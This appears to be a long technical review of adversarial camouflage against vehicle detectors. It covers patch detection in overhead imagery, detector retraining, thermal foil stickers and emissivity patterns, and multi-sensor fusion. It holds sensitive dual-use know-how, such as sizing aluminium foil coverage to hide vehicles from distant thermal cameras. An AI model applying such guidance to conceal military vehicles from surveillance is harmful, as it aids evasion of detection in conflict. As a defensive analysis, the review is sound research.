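The best-known test of a pattern detector is now four years old. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, took ten existing patches, some made by Thys and colleagues to hide people and some by the Dutch-led team to hide aircraft. Van Etten pasted them onto 1,667 satellite image tiles, at random sizes and positions according to IQT, and used the tiles to train a version of YOLO adapted to overhead images. On 1,029 other tiles, the patch detector achieved an F1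 score of 0.999. F1 combines precision and recall, so both false alarms and misses lower it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If each test tile held one patch, a score of 0.999 means the detector made only about two errors in total. But it had trained on the same ten patches that appeared in the test, and software had pasted them into the tiles, so none of them was faded or dirty.

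Van Etten then ran a harder test on drone photographs taken from many heights and angles. A detector for buses, cars, trucks and vans had an average F1 of 0.55 on these photographs, so it was fairly weak even without camouflage. Van Etten made 24 new patches to fool it, varying their size, colours and opacity, and they cut its average F1 to 0.38. A patch detector trained on ten of the 24 found the whole set with an average F1 of 0.68, about 24% higher than the vehicle detector's score without patches. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to find.

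The averages below, calculated from Van Etten's individual results, separate the patches used in training from the rest.

| Patches | F1 for vehicles | F1 for patches |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.55 | – |
| Ten used to train the patch detector | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Twelve others | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Greyscale patch A | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Greyscale patch B | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The patch detector did almost as well on the twelve unfamiliar patches as on the ten familiar ones. But the same program made all 22 against the same target detector, so they may have looked much alike.

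### Lasting stealth or a gap in the training set?

The two greyscale patches are the exceptions. Patch A hid vehicles better than any of the other 23, and the patch detector rarely found it. Van Etten thinks the detector missed the greyscale patches largely because it was trained on coloured ones.

The names of the patches give some reason to doubt this. Two of the ten training patches have "gray" in their names. So do four other unfamiliar patches, which the patch detector found with scores of 0.61 to 0.89. The two exceptions are also labelled "tiny", but a coloured patch with that label scored 0.80. Neither the gray colour nor the tiny size seems to explain the result alone, although the combination might.

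Adding patch A to the training set and testing on patch B would have helped to settle the question, but Van Etten didn't run this test. A score of about 0.7 for patch B would suggest a gap in the original training set. If the detector still missed both patches after training on them, that would be much stronger evidence that their stealth would last. Van Etten also left open how large a library of patches a defender would need.

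Later work on detecting people suggests that training on a wider variety of patches closes much of the gap. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch. They used part of the collection to retrain three programs that locate patches so that software can blank them out before the ordinary detector runs. Against one kind of patch left out of the training, SAC had raised the AP@0.5 for people only to 0.04 before retraining, but raised it to 0.71 afterward. On the same patches, NAPGuard improved from 0.52 to 0.73. Retraining helped Ad-YOLO much less, raising its figure only from 0.18 to 0.22.

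Training on a single pattern is much less effective. In tests on general photographs, *The Unseen Adversaries* reports about 99% accuracy in recognising patches of the kind used in training, but the best method averaged 77% to 80% on unfamiliar patches. The paper warns that the higher figure can give "a false sense of security".

Van Etten's exceptions therefore look more like a gap in detection than lasting stealth. This only partly reassures a defender, who may not learn where the gaps are until someone uses one.

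Natural-looking patches are harder to find, but they are also less effective at preventing detection. Before retraining, the SAC defence made no difference to detection of people carrying two such kinds of patch. But even with no defence, AP@0.5 stayed above 0.7 against those patches, while the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues cut it to 0.34.

A designer who knows the patch finder can also compute a pattern against both it and the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks got past many defences, including SAC. The most robust defences either used complex or random processing or detected properties that a patch needs to work, so suppressing those properties also weakens the patch.

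### What an alarm reveals

A patch on a roof moves with the vehicle, so a box around the patch gives the vehicle's position to within a few metres. The box may not show whether the vehicle is a van or a fuel truck, but an analyst can check the image. When the pattern is on the ground, like the squares in the model-aircraft tests, detecting it gives the location of the parking place, whether or not an aircraft is still there.

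Blanking out a pattern that covers the vehicle's whole body is less useful, because it also removes most of the vehicle from the image. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten defences of several kinds, including patch finders, on computer-generated people in adversarial clothing. The clothing had been designed with each defence in mind, and no defence raised AP@0.5 above 0.06. However, a defender who only wants the vehicle's position doesn't need to recover its outline, and a box around the pattern would be enough.

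Whether the alarms are worth checking depends on how rare the patterns are. If a patch detector has a precision and recall of 0.68, which would give Van Etten's average F1, then for every 100 patches in the images it finds 68, misses 32 and raises 32 false alarms. If patches become 100 times rarer and the scenery stays the same, the detector still raises 32 false alarms but finds an average of only 0.68 real patches, so about 98% of its alarms are false.

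Even then, the alarms may be useful. If the 33 or so alarms come from 10,000 images, an analyst can check them all in a few minutes. If they come from 33 images, the detector has saved no work. A program that acts on alarms automatically would need a far lower false alarm rate.

The kind of false alarm also matters. If the patch detector mistakes an ordinary camouflage scheme or a car covered in anime characters for an adversarial pattern, it has still found a vehicle. False alarms on murals, advertising banners and playground markings are worse because they don't lead to a vehicle. In photographs of printed patches, Zheng and colleagues found that a program called PAD tended to mistake people for patches, so blanking out what it flagged could remove the people the detector was looking for. An opponent could also spread printed sheets over empty ground to create false alarms on purpose.

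### Retraining the vehicle detector

No published experiment seems to have retrained a vehicle detector on whole-car textures and then tested it on textures it was not trained on. The closest work is on roof patches for cars and patterned clothing for people.

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used overhead images of the street where the Adelaide team had tested its roof patches, with 780 labelled images for training and 63 for testing. The method never trains on an adversarial pattern. It first adapts YOLOv3 to the street with ordinary training. It then blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and pastes squares of random noise onto the cars, so that the detector learns to recognise a car with something on its roof. A final stage mixes in the original backgrounds, because the detector would otherwise report cars wherever the image wasn't black.

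The table gives the average confidence for cars in the test images. "Ordinary retraining" means training on the same street with simulated weather but no patches.

| Roof | Original detector | Ordinary retraining | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch computed on the original detector | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital patch computed on the detector being tested | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
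| Printed patch computed on the original detector | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

ARMOR held up well against a patch made for the old detector, whether the patch was digital or printed. A new patch computed with full access to the retrained detector lowered the average score to 0.62. The standard deviation was 0.20, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars would fall below a threshold of 0.5. The strongest variant of the attack the researchers tried lowered the average to 0.48.

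The benefit looks much smaller when measured by average precision. Against patches computed on the detector being tested, ordinary retraining gave an average precision of 0.95 and ARMOR 0.97. With ordinary retraining, the detector's confidence in the cars had collapsed, but it still ranked them above nearly everything else in the images. A defender watching this one street could therefore have recovered most of them by lowering the confidence threshold. That might not work elsewhere, since the training and test images came from the same video and had much the same background.

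On the original street, ARMOR was slightly less confident on unpatched cars, at 0.92 against 0.96. The loss was similar in a car park filmed by drone, where the researchers trained on only 541 images. It was much larger in a test with moving toy cars. Despite motion blur, the ordinarily retrained detector scored 0.95 on unpatched cars, but ARMOR scored only 0.65. Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR relies more on the car's own appearance, which blur changes.

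If painted vehicles are rare, even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary vehicles can outweigh the benefit of retraining. Suppose 10 vehicles in 10,000 carry a pattern. Retraining could recover at most those 10, but if it also made the detector miss another 1% of the ordinary vehicles, it would lose about 100. A traffic department would reject that trade, though an army might accept it if the 10 were missile launchers.

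Defending against large textures takes different training from defending against small patches. The PBCAT team retrained detectors on the 118,287 training images in COCO. At each step, they added small adversarial patches where the detector was most sensitive, plus faint adversarial noise over the whole image. They then generated two kinds of adversarial clothing to fool each finished detector. An ordinary Faster R-CNN had an AP@0.5 of almost zero on people in this clothing, while the retrained one reached 0.60 and 0.56. Training on patches alone left the scores at 0.02 and 0.01, so a detector trained only against roof patches may still fail against a full wrap.

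PBCAT reduced accuracy only slightly on people in ordinary clothes, with AP@0.5 falling from 0.962 to 0.954 on real photographs. But its protection was uneven. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, the score was 0.17 for one kind of clothing and 0.57 for the other. The method also starts from an adversarially trained network, and Li and colleagues knew of none for the YOLO family.

Retraining can also introduce a new fault. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* that if adversarial textures repeatedly appear on people during training, a detector can start to treat the texture as evidence of a person. The same could happen with vehicles, and the detector might then classify a patterned tarpaulin with nothing under it as a truck. Tests that show the pattern only on real vehicles would miss this fault, which might even raise the detector's score.

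### Repainting against retraining

Computing a new pattern takes little hardware. Liang and colleagues trained their whole-car texture on one graphics processor, with three passes through 20,000 simulated images. Retraining Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight less powerful processors, or 352 processor-hours.

The designer has to print the pattern and fit it to every vehicle, while the defender can copy one retrained detector to every camera. In an invented example, an army wraps 200 trucks at $2,000 each, and the defender's detector learns to spot the pattern after 30 days. The army has spent $400,000, or about $67 per truck per day of concealment. Retraining the detector costs $352 at an assumed $1 per processor-hour. Labelling data, then testing and installing the new software, would probably cost far more than that, but the total wouldn't grow with the number of trucks.

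Smaller patterns are cheaper to replace. Shrestha and colleagues describe removable roof decals that can be printed on adhesive vinyl. A $100 decal that worked for 30 days would cost about $3 a day, but their decals had little more effect than a control of the same size.

The 30 days are harder to estimate than the prices. A vehicle that the detector misses leaves no entry in its log, so the defender may learn of a new pattern only when a person sees one. After that, the response could be fast. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by adding examples of new patches to a database, which a vision-language model uses when it examines an image. It reports accuracy of up to 98% in recognising patches. A defender can also compute attacks on its own detector in advance, as PBCAT does during training, rather than wait for new patterns to appear.

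The painter faces a similar delay, because a truck's crew won't be told that the enemy's software has changed and may keep relying on a pattern that no longer works. To replace it with an equally effective one, the designer would need access to the new detector. Faster R-CNN retrained with PBCAT scored 0.78 on people carrying patches computed with such access, but 0.91 and 0.86 against two kinds of patch computed on the ordinary version. Updating the detector often and keeping it secret can therefore make repainting much less worthwhile, while a drone that is never updated stays as easy to fool as when it was built.

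## Can a vehicle be hidden from a thermal camera?

Most adversarial camouflage works through colour, which hardly registers on a thermal camera. The camera records heat radiation, usually at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, roughly 20 times those of visible light. Red and green ink at the same temperature look nearly identical at these wavelengths, so a car in a vivid wrap looks like an ordinary warm car. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that hot and cold materials can't reproduce the textures that fool an ordinary camera. The designer needs a pattern of different temperatures or materials rather than colours.

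### What the camera records

The radiation from a surface depends on its temperature and its emissivity, the fraction of the maximum possible heat radiation that it emits at that temperature. Paint and rubber have an emissivity of about 0.9, and polished aluminium less than 0.1. The lower an opaque surface's emissivity, the more of the incoming heat radiation it reflects, so a thermal camera pointed at shiny metal records mostly radiation reflected from the surroundings.

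Total heat radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, measured in kelvin (K). Adding the emitted and reflected parts gives the temperature that the surface appears to have:

apparent temperature⁴ = emissivity × surface temperature⁴ + (1 − emissivity) × surroundings' temperature⁴

Under a sky that radiates like a surface at 250 K, a car roof at 300 K (27 °C) with an emissivity of 0.95 appears to a thermal camera to be at 298 K. Covering the roof with a thin film of emissivity 0.2 lowers its apparent temperature to 262 K (−11 °C), although the roof is still at 27 °C.

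This is a simplification because the formula covers the whole spectrum and a camera records only part of it. Clear, dry air emits little between 8 and 14 micrometres, so a clear sky can look even colder to the camera.

Side panels reflect mostly the ground, which is much warmer than the sky. If the ground is at 295 K, the film on a door looks like 296 K and the paint like 300 K. A useful approximation is:

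apparent difference ≈ difference in emissivity × (surface temperature − surroundings' temperature)

If the car and its surroundings are at the same temperature, a pattern made only of different emissivities disappears.

A thermal camera can easily record even a 4 K difference. The FLIR Tau2, which took the street images that several research groups use for training, has a noise level below 0.06 K. But the detector receives only shades of grey. Suppose a simple camera spreads 256 shades evenly over a scene that spans 20 K. A 4 K difference then covers 51 shades. If a hot exhaust comes into view and widens the range to 120 K, the same difference covers only about 9. Real cameras use more elaborate processing, which can enlarge a small heat source into a blob big enough to affect a detector, according to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks on self-driving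 vehicles.

### Patterns with and without a power supply

Research on thermal patterns began with people. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, mounted small bulbs on a board to imitate extra sources of heat. According to the survey, such boards cost about $5 and cut YOLOv3's average precision on pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded video. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *HOTCOLD Block*, replaced the bulbs with wearable warming and cooling pastes.

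Other designs need no power. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a shirt with a pattern like a QR code, made of aerogel, a very light insulator that keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) simplified this to plain patches of insulation, computing only their outline and position. The tests included people and vehicles, but the vehicles were models, and the method computed a new patch for each image.

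Insulation is less suitable for most of a car. A person's skin supplies steady heat for the aerogel to block, but only the bonnet and exhaust of a car have a strong heat source behind them. On a door, a low-emissivity film makes more sense because it works without a heat source behind it, provided the surroundings are at a different temperature from the door.

Heated patterns would work on any panel, but they are hard to maintain. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems: heat spreads sideways and blurs the edges, moving air carries it away, and batteries run down. As a rough estimate, a surface in a light wind loses 15 watts per square metre for each degree above the air temperature. Keeping 5 square metres of panel 10 degrees warmer than the air would therefore take about 750 watts. A running engine could easily supply this, but a small battery would not last long.

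Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at China's National University of Defense Technology, use power to change a patch's emissivity. Its 24 cells each change by 0.32 when the voltage switches between −2.5 and +2.5 volts. The patch needs no heating or cooling, and its edges stay sharp. The light and dark cells differed by only 2 to 3 °C in the thermal image, which by the approximation above suggests the surroundings were about 8 °C cooler than the patch. The team tested it on people, not vehicles.

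### Aluminium stickers on real cars

The best evidence for vehicles comes from *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The team wanted one set of stickers that would hide a Mercedes-Benz A200L from every side, so they began with a 3D model. They photographed a real car with a thermal camera while its engine was running and fitted pieces of the photographs onto the model's texture, so the simulated car had a warm bonnet and cooler doors, like the real one.

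A sticker has the same emissivity all over, so there were no colours to optimise. Instead, the computer adjusted the outline and position of five stickers on the doors, roof, bonnet and rear. It drew each outline by deforming a three-dimensional blob and using the blob's shadow, and it also adjusted the angle of projection. Zhu and colleagues hoped that the extra dimension would lead to better solutions, and point out that older methods needed rules to stop an outline from crossing itself or splitting into pieces.

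The main part of the loss was the objectness score of Faster R-CNN, which the team had retrained on thermal street images. Four smaller terms kept the blob smooth so that someone could cut out its shadow by hand:

loss = objectness + *w*₁ × angles between neighbouring faces + *w*₂ × edge length + *w*₃ × distance from a sphere + *w*₄ × unevenness of the mesh

A few control points set the shape of the blob's surface, which also prevented spikes. During training, the software randomly varied the stickers' outlines, positions and brightness to allow for cutting and fitting errors and temperature changes. A differentiable renderer then passed gradients from the detector back to the control points.

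The team made the real stickers from aluminium film 0.08 mm thick. They give the emissivity of aluminium as about 0.1 and that of the car as about 0.8. They attribute the car's value to steel, but paint is the more likely reason. Each sticker took about 13 minutes to make and cost about 20 cents.

The full-size test used a black car and a white one, in outdoor and underground car parks, on a sunny day at about 25 °C. The researchers tested the same car with adversarial stickers, with randomly shaped stickers and with no stickers. They recorded 30 videos of about two minutes each and extracted 3,688 images. The table shows the percentage of cars that Faster R-CNN missed at a confidence threshold of 0.6.

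| Test | Adversarial stickers | Random stickers | No stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 96.3 | 18.3 | 2.1 |
| 1:24 model car, heated with hot water | 84.9 | 35.4 | 19.1 |
| Real cars, engine running | 91.5 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Real cars, engine off for an hour | 88.4 | 5.7 | 1.9 |

The random stickers make this a better test than the visible-light trials of wrapped cars, which had no comparable control. Foil in arbitrary shapes barely affected the detector, so the result depends on the foil's shape and placement. The 3,688 images amount to far fewer independent trials because images from the same video resemble each other, but that can't explain a gap of 85 percentage points.

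The model car was a poor guide to how stickers would work on real cars. The detector missed the model in 19% of images even without stickers, and random stickers seemed to work almost six times as well on it as on the real cars. The model was filled with hot water, so it warmed differently from a car with an engine at one end.

The published results by angle and distance come only from simulation. Zhu and colleagues sampled the full circle around the car in steps of 20 degrees, camera pitches from level to straight down in steps of 6 degrees, and distances from 1 to 8 metres. The attack's success rate stayed above 80% for most angles and distances, but fell at 2 metres and when the camera faced the car at 0 or 180 degrees. They suggest that the detector's training images may have contained more such views.

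In the full-size test, the camera stood on a tripod 1 to 2 metres high. At a height of 2 metres and a distance of 5 metres, it views a 1.4-metre-high roof at an angle of only about 7 degrees. The test therefore provides little evidence about drones, although foil should produce the strongest contrast on the roof, where it reflects the sky. Most surveillance cameras would also be much farther away than 8 metres, the longest simulated distance.

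Zhu and colleagues computed the stickers with full access to the detector and tested them on other detectors only in simulation. Six other detectors missed the stickered car in 73% to 96% of images, but any foil easily confused some of them. Random stickers hid the car from YOLOv3 in 50% of images, compared with 87% for the computed ones. The gap was wider for Deformable DETR, with 24% for random stickers and 84% for computed ones.

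The team also used the same model of car for the photographs and the tests. A different model has its engine, exhaust and panels in other places, so it would probably need its own thermal photographs and stickers.

### Thermal images from drones

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, put boards on the roofs of real cars and filmed them with drones that carried both thermal and ordinary cameras. They used printed colours instead of foil. Colour hardly affects the radiation directly, but in daylight it affects how much the surface warms up. They describe this with a heat balance:

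surface temperature⁴ = (absorbed share of sunlight × sunlight) ÷ (emissivity × σ) + air temperature⁴

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in SI units. The paper gives the absorbed share of sunlight as about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. With sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, an emissivity of 0.95 and air at 27 °C, the formula gives 51 °C for white and 110 °C for black. The figure for black is too high, since a black board in the sun stays below the boiling point of water. The formula leaves out the heat carried away by moving air, so it overstates the contrast between black and white, especially on a windy day.

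The team trained a small network to predict the thermal shade of each printed colour rather than relying on this formula. For training data, they printed colour gradients on foam boards and photographed them with both cameras at once. They could then use gradient descent through the network to adjust the printed colours and lower the detector's score in the thermal image.

The finished boards were 1.2 metres square and left the windscreen clear. Long and colleagues report that, depending on the board, they worked from 10 or 20 metres to 90 or 100 metres, and at angles of up to 50 or 60 degrees between the board and the camera. The researchers don't say how often a board had to succeed to count as working, or how many flights or frames they used.

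The comparison with plain boards has a similar problem. Blue, green, red, white and yellow boards reportedly hid the car from a thermal detector 5% to 11% of the time, while the computed board did so 75.6% of the time. The paper presents these as real-world results, but the computed board's two scores, 71.5% in visible light and 75.6% in infrared, also appear among its digital results for YOLOv5, where they belong to different confidence thresholds, so it is unclear how much of the comparison took place on real roofs.

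At night there is no sunlight to heat the pattern, so all its colours settle near the air temperature and it fades from the thermal image. Long and colleagues still report 63% to 73% success on digital images from the low-light collection LLVIP. Software can add a sun-heated pattern to a night image, but a real board would not show that pattern without the sun.

Huang, Nie and colleagues (*MEC-Patch*, 2026) try to avoid this dependence on weather by using materials with different emissivities. Their patch, which also targets visible-light cameras, is divided like a dartboard. A genetic algorithm chooses each segment's material from about 20 options, such as aluminium (emissivity 0.15) and ceramic (0.90). The patches defeated five detectors 64% to 82% of the time when pasted onto drone images of vehicles. In simulated snowfields, deserts and cities at night, they succeeded 54% to 59% of the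 time, while random patches succeeded at most 1.4% of the time.

Huang and colleagues ignore reflected radiation, however, arguing that a surface's own emission dominates under normal driving conditions. This is usually wrong for aluminium. A 300 K surface with an emissivity of 0.15 would appear to be at 187 K (−86 °C) if it reflected nothing, but at 296 K if it reflected ground at 295 K. Huang and colleagues also argue that the contrast between materials stays stable from −20 to 50 °C, but once reflection is included, the contrast depends on the temperature difference between the car and its surroundings. The idea may still work on roofs under a clear sky, but nobody has tested it outside a simulation.

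Other digital tests suggest that simple shapes can fool a thermal vehicle detector. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) reports average success rates of 77% with lines, 82% with triangles and 50% with ellipses. *Adversarial Infrared Curves* (2023) reports 80.5% against Faster R-CNN but only 42.5% on average, with about 306 queries per attack. A thermal camera records one shade per pixel instead of three colours, so a detector has less detail to use.

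For military vehicles, the clearest thermal evidence is still digital. Van Lier and colleagues added overlays to films of tanks and other vehicles without changing the vehicles themselves. There seems to be no published trial of a computed thermal pattern on a full-size military vehicle.

### Engine heat, sun, rain and the time of day

A sticker's contrast with the paint changes during the day, although its outline stays the same. The values in the table come from applying the fourth-power formula to aluminium film (emissivity 0.1) and paint (0.8), assuming the film is as warm as the panel underneath. Both emissivities are from the sticker study.

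| Situation | Panel | Surroundings | Paint looks warmer than film by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnet above a hot engine, clear sky | 330 K | 250 K | 56 K |
| Roof, clear sky | 300 K | 250 K | 35 K |
| Roof, low cloud | 300 K | 290 K | 7 K |
| Door facing the ground | 300 K | 295 K | 4 K |
| Car left overnight in a garage | 290 K | 290 K | 0 K |

Engine heat therefore makes the pattern on the bonnet stronger, which fits the small drop in success after the engine had been off for an hour. But it also warms parts that no sticker covers. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-heated parts as cues for detecting camouflaged vehicles. Driving also warms the tyres and brakes. The sticker trials took place in car parks, so they don't show whether the pattern would work on a car that had just come off a motorway.

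Sunlight also creates thermal patterns on a car, because it warms the side facing the sun and heats dark panels more than pale ones. Many military cameras work at 3 to 5 micrometres, where reflected sunlight is much stronger than in the long-wave band. Foil that looks dark to a long-wave camera may reflect a bright flash of sunlight into these cameras. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their patch only for the long-wave band.

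Rain is probably worse for foil than any of this. Water has an emissivity of about 0.95 in the long-wave band, and a continuous film a tenth of a millimetre thick is enough to hide the metal below. A wet sticker would look much like wet paint. Dew, mud and dust could have the same effect. The full-size sticker test took place on one sunny day, so it provides no evidence about wet or dirty stickers.

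Temperature also limits how well insulation can hide something. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), volunteers wore coats with 36 aerogel squares inside. A detector missed the volunteers in 80% of images indoors and 77% outdoors, compared with 27% and 23% when the squares were in random positions. Above about 30 °C, the outside of the aerogel approaches body temperature, so the squares fade from the image. The team had photographed the same clothes by day and night, indoors and outdoors, and trained on all four versions, which a vehicle designer could also do.

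A parked vehicle usually warms and cools at a different rate from the soil around it, so the two typically reach the same temperature twice a day, once in the morning and once in the evening. At those times, stickers on the doors lose most of their contrast, but the vehicle itself is also harder to see.

The background affects how well a patch works, even when the pattern stays sharp. Chen and colleagues made wearable patches from foil and insulating tape, and computed one pattern for vegetation, one for towns and one for general use. The table shows how often the detector missed the wearer.

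| Foil patch | In vegetation | In town |
|---|---|---|
| General | 82% | 53% |
| Computed for vegetation | 91% | 31% |
| Computed for towns | 69% | 80% |

A vehicle with the vegetation pattern might be well hidden in a field but much easier to detect in the next village. The switchable patch is meant to solve this by changing its pattern, but it worked less well than the foil patches, which someone has to change by hand. With the right pattern for each setting, it succeeded 82% of the time in vegetation and 56% in town. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.55% for switching, but in vegetation and in town only the foil patches came near that figure.

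### How this differs from ordinary thermal camouflage

Ordinary thermal camouflage tries to make the whole vehicle look as warm as its background, because an object disappears from an infrared camera when its apparent temperature matches that of the background (*A visible-infrared compatible camouflage photonic crystal with enhanced emission in 5~8 μm*, 2021). Coatings, insulation and cooler exhausts can help. An adversarial pattern may instead increase the contrast by putting large cold shapes on a warm car, which someone looking at the thermal image would probably notice.

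Against a detector at close range, reducing heat alone can be less effective than using a pattern. The 2022 aerogel shirt lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 64.6% with the computed pattern and 28.3% with a random one. Clothing that insulated the whole body lowered it by only 22.8%. A fully insulated person still has a person's outline, but it appears cold instead of warm. The same may apply to a car wrapped entirely in foil, but the sticker study didn't test one.

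At long range, the total area of foil could matter more than its shape. With its 13 mm lens, the FLIR Tau2 records about 13 cm of a target per pixel at 100 metres, so a car 4.5 metres long covers about 34 pixels. At 1 kilometre it covers three or four, and the camera averages the foil stickers with the paint. If the painted surfaces look 8 K warmer than the background and the foil looks 27 K colder, covering a fifth of the visible area with foil brings the average to only 1 K above the background, and the car blends in. Covering two fifths brings the average to 6 K below the background, and the car shows up as a cold spot. A designer who expects distant cameras should therefore choose the area of foil before its shape.

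Ordinary camouflage doesn't depend on a particular detector, but it also has trouble when conditions change. *Controlling thermal emission with metasurfaces and its applications* (2024) notes that traditional thermal camouflage works only at specific background temperatures, which is why researchers want surfaces that adjust themselves. Machine Design's *IR camouflage lets tanks hide in plain sight* (2011) describes one such system, Adaptiv, which covers a tank in hexagonal panels. The panels use relatively little power and can also display patterns or letters to identify the vehicle to its own side. In principle, they could also display an adversarial pattern and change it when the vehicle moves from a field into a town.

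## Do additional sensors defeat the camouflage?

A car in an adversarial wrap still has a warm engine, a metal body and the shape of a car. The wrap changes the colours an ordinary camera records, so a sensor that measures something else may find the car as easily as before. The table lists the main overhead sensors.

| Sensor | What it measures | Does the colour of the paint affect it? |
|---|---|---|
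| Visible camera | Reflected light in three broad bands | Yes |
| Near-infrared or hyperspectral camera | Reflected light beyond red, or in many narrow bands | Partly, depending on the pigment |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation | Hardly, except where the sun warms dark areas more |
| Polarisation camera | The direction in which reflected light vibrates | A little, but gloss matters more |
| Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) | Echoes of radio waves | No |
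| Lidar | The time a laser pulse takes to return | It changes the strength of the echo, rarely the distance |

Green paint that matches foliage to the eye may fail just beyond the visible range. Leaves look dark in red light because chlorophyll absorbs it, but they reflect roughly half of the near-infrared light that reaches them. A common index of vegetation compares the two:

index = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

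A leaf that reflects 5% of red light and 50% of near-infrared has a vegetation index (NDVI) of 0.82. A paint that reflects 5% of red but only 15% of near-infrared has an index of 0.50, and a truck painted with it looks dark against bright leaves in a near-infrared image. Manufacturers can choose pigments that match leaves in this band too. A hyperspectral camera makes this harder because it splits the light into dozens or hundreds of bands, and the paint has to match the leaf in all of them.

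The designer of an adversarial pattern usually controls only red, green and blue. Many coloured inks are nearly transparent in the near-infrared, so a near-infrared camera may record mainly the plain film underneath. Similarly, the paints computed to fool the satellite cloud detector did little against a version of the detector that used all of the satellite's bands.

The polarisation of reflected light depends more on the surface than on its colour. Light reflected at a slant from glass or gloss paint vibrates mostly in one direction, while rough soil mixes the directions. A polarisation camera measures brightness through polarising filters set at several angles. If a windscreen's brightness varies between 0.30 and 0.10 as the filter angle changes, its degree of polarisation is (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.5. Soil that varies between 0.21 and 0.19 has a degree of polarisation of 0.05.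 A matt coating lowers the value for a car's bodywork, but the windows may still stand out.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own radio waves, so it works at night and through cloud. Its wavelength is often about 3 cm, so a layer of paint 0.1 mm thick has almost no effect on it. The aluminium stickers that hid cars from thermal detectors would also have almost no effect, because the steel underneath already reflects radar. Absorbing materials do weaken the echo, and engineers have tested flexible absorbing sheets outdoors under a drone-borne SAR, but these sheets do not mislead a detector.

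Lidar measures shape by timing the echoes of laser pulses. From overhead, the echo from a car roof 1.5 metres above the ground returns 10 nanoseconds earlier than the echo from the ground. A flat pattern doesn't change the roof's height, although very dark paint can weaken the echo until the sensor can no longer detect it.

### Three sensors on a drone

Researchers at Fuzhou University and elsewhere tested three of these sensors together in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*. Their drone carried a thermal camera, a polarisation camera and a spectral camera with 25 red and near-infrared bands from 665 to 960 nanometres. They collected 3,726 sets of simultaneous images of camouflaged model vehicles among vegetation, buildings and bare ground. The models were a jeep and metal and plastic versions of tanks and missile vehicles. The targets were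 small in the images. The jeep, for example, covered about 700 pixels of the polarisation image on average, equivalent to a square 26 pixels wide.

The researchers trained a separate YOLOv5 detector for each camera and mapped all the bounding boxes onto one image. They accepted a detection if at least two detectors found the same object, or if a single detector gave it a confidence above 0.75. The table compares this rule with the alternatives.

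| Input | Mean average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 0.731 | 0.873 | 0.522 |
| Spectral | 0.757 | 0.923 | 0.586 |
| Polarisation | 0.772 | 0.917 | 0.616 |
| All three, images stacked | 0.783 | 0.921 | 0.636 |
| All three, boxes pooled | 0.433 | 0.460 | 0.694 |
| All three, vote | 0.827 | 0.899 | 0.704 |

The vote detected 70% of the vehicles, compared with 62% for the best single camera, at about the same precision. The cameras failed in different places. In one example, the thermal camera missed the metal tank, which the researchers attribute to bare metal's low emissivity, while the spectral camera raised false alarms in woodland.

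The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests, because the paper gives the polarisation camera's score as 0.772 there and 0.738 elsewhere without explaining the discrepancy. The 0.034 difference is more than half of the improvement attributed to the vote.

The study tested only conventional camouflage, so it doesn't show how well any of these cameras would work against an adversarial pattern. It also gives no score for an ordinary colour camera, which the drone carried only for reference. The polarisation detector might be less protected than its name implies, because its input was three brightness images taken through filters in visible light, and a painted pattern would still appear in them. The spectral images also include some red light, so a pattern could appear there too. If a pattern fooled both detectors, only the thermal camera would remain, and its confidence would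 have to exceed 0.75 on its own.

### How to combine sensors, and what can go wrong

Engineers can merge the raw data, merge the features or combine the decisions. In early fusion, the software stacks the images from all the sensors and runs one detector on the stack. The images must be accurately aligned, or the warm engine in one will lie beside the car in the other. In middle fusion, separate layers extract features from each image, and the network then merges them. Three such methods scored between 0.734 and 0.771 in the drone study, no better than the polarisation camera alone, which the researchers attribute partly to misalignment.

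Both designs produce one score from all the sensors. A pattern that strongly disturbs the colour features could in principle lower that score even if the thermal image hasn't changed.

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and a rule combines the results. A pattern in visible colours then leaves the thermal detector's score alone, but the rule decides whether that is enough. In an invented example, a colour camera misses 60% of patterned vehicles and a thermal camera misses 20%. The colour camera raises a false alarm in 5% of empty images and the thermal camera in 10%. If all their errors are independent, the results are:

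| Rule | Vehicles missed | False alarms in empty images |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 60% | 5% |
| Thermal camera only | 20% | 10% |
| Alarm if either detects | 12% | 14.5% |
| Alarm only if both detect | 68% | 0.5% |

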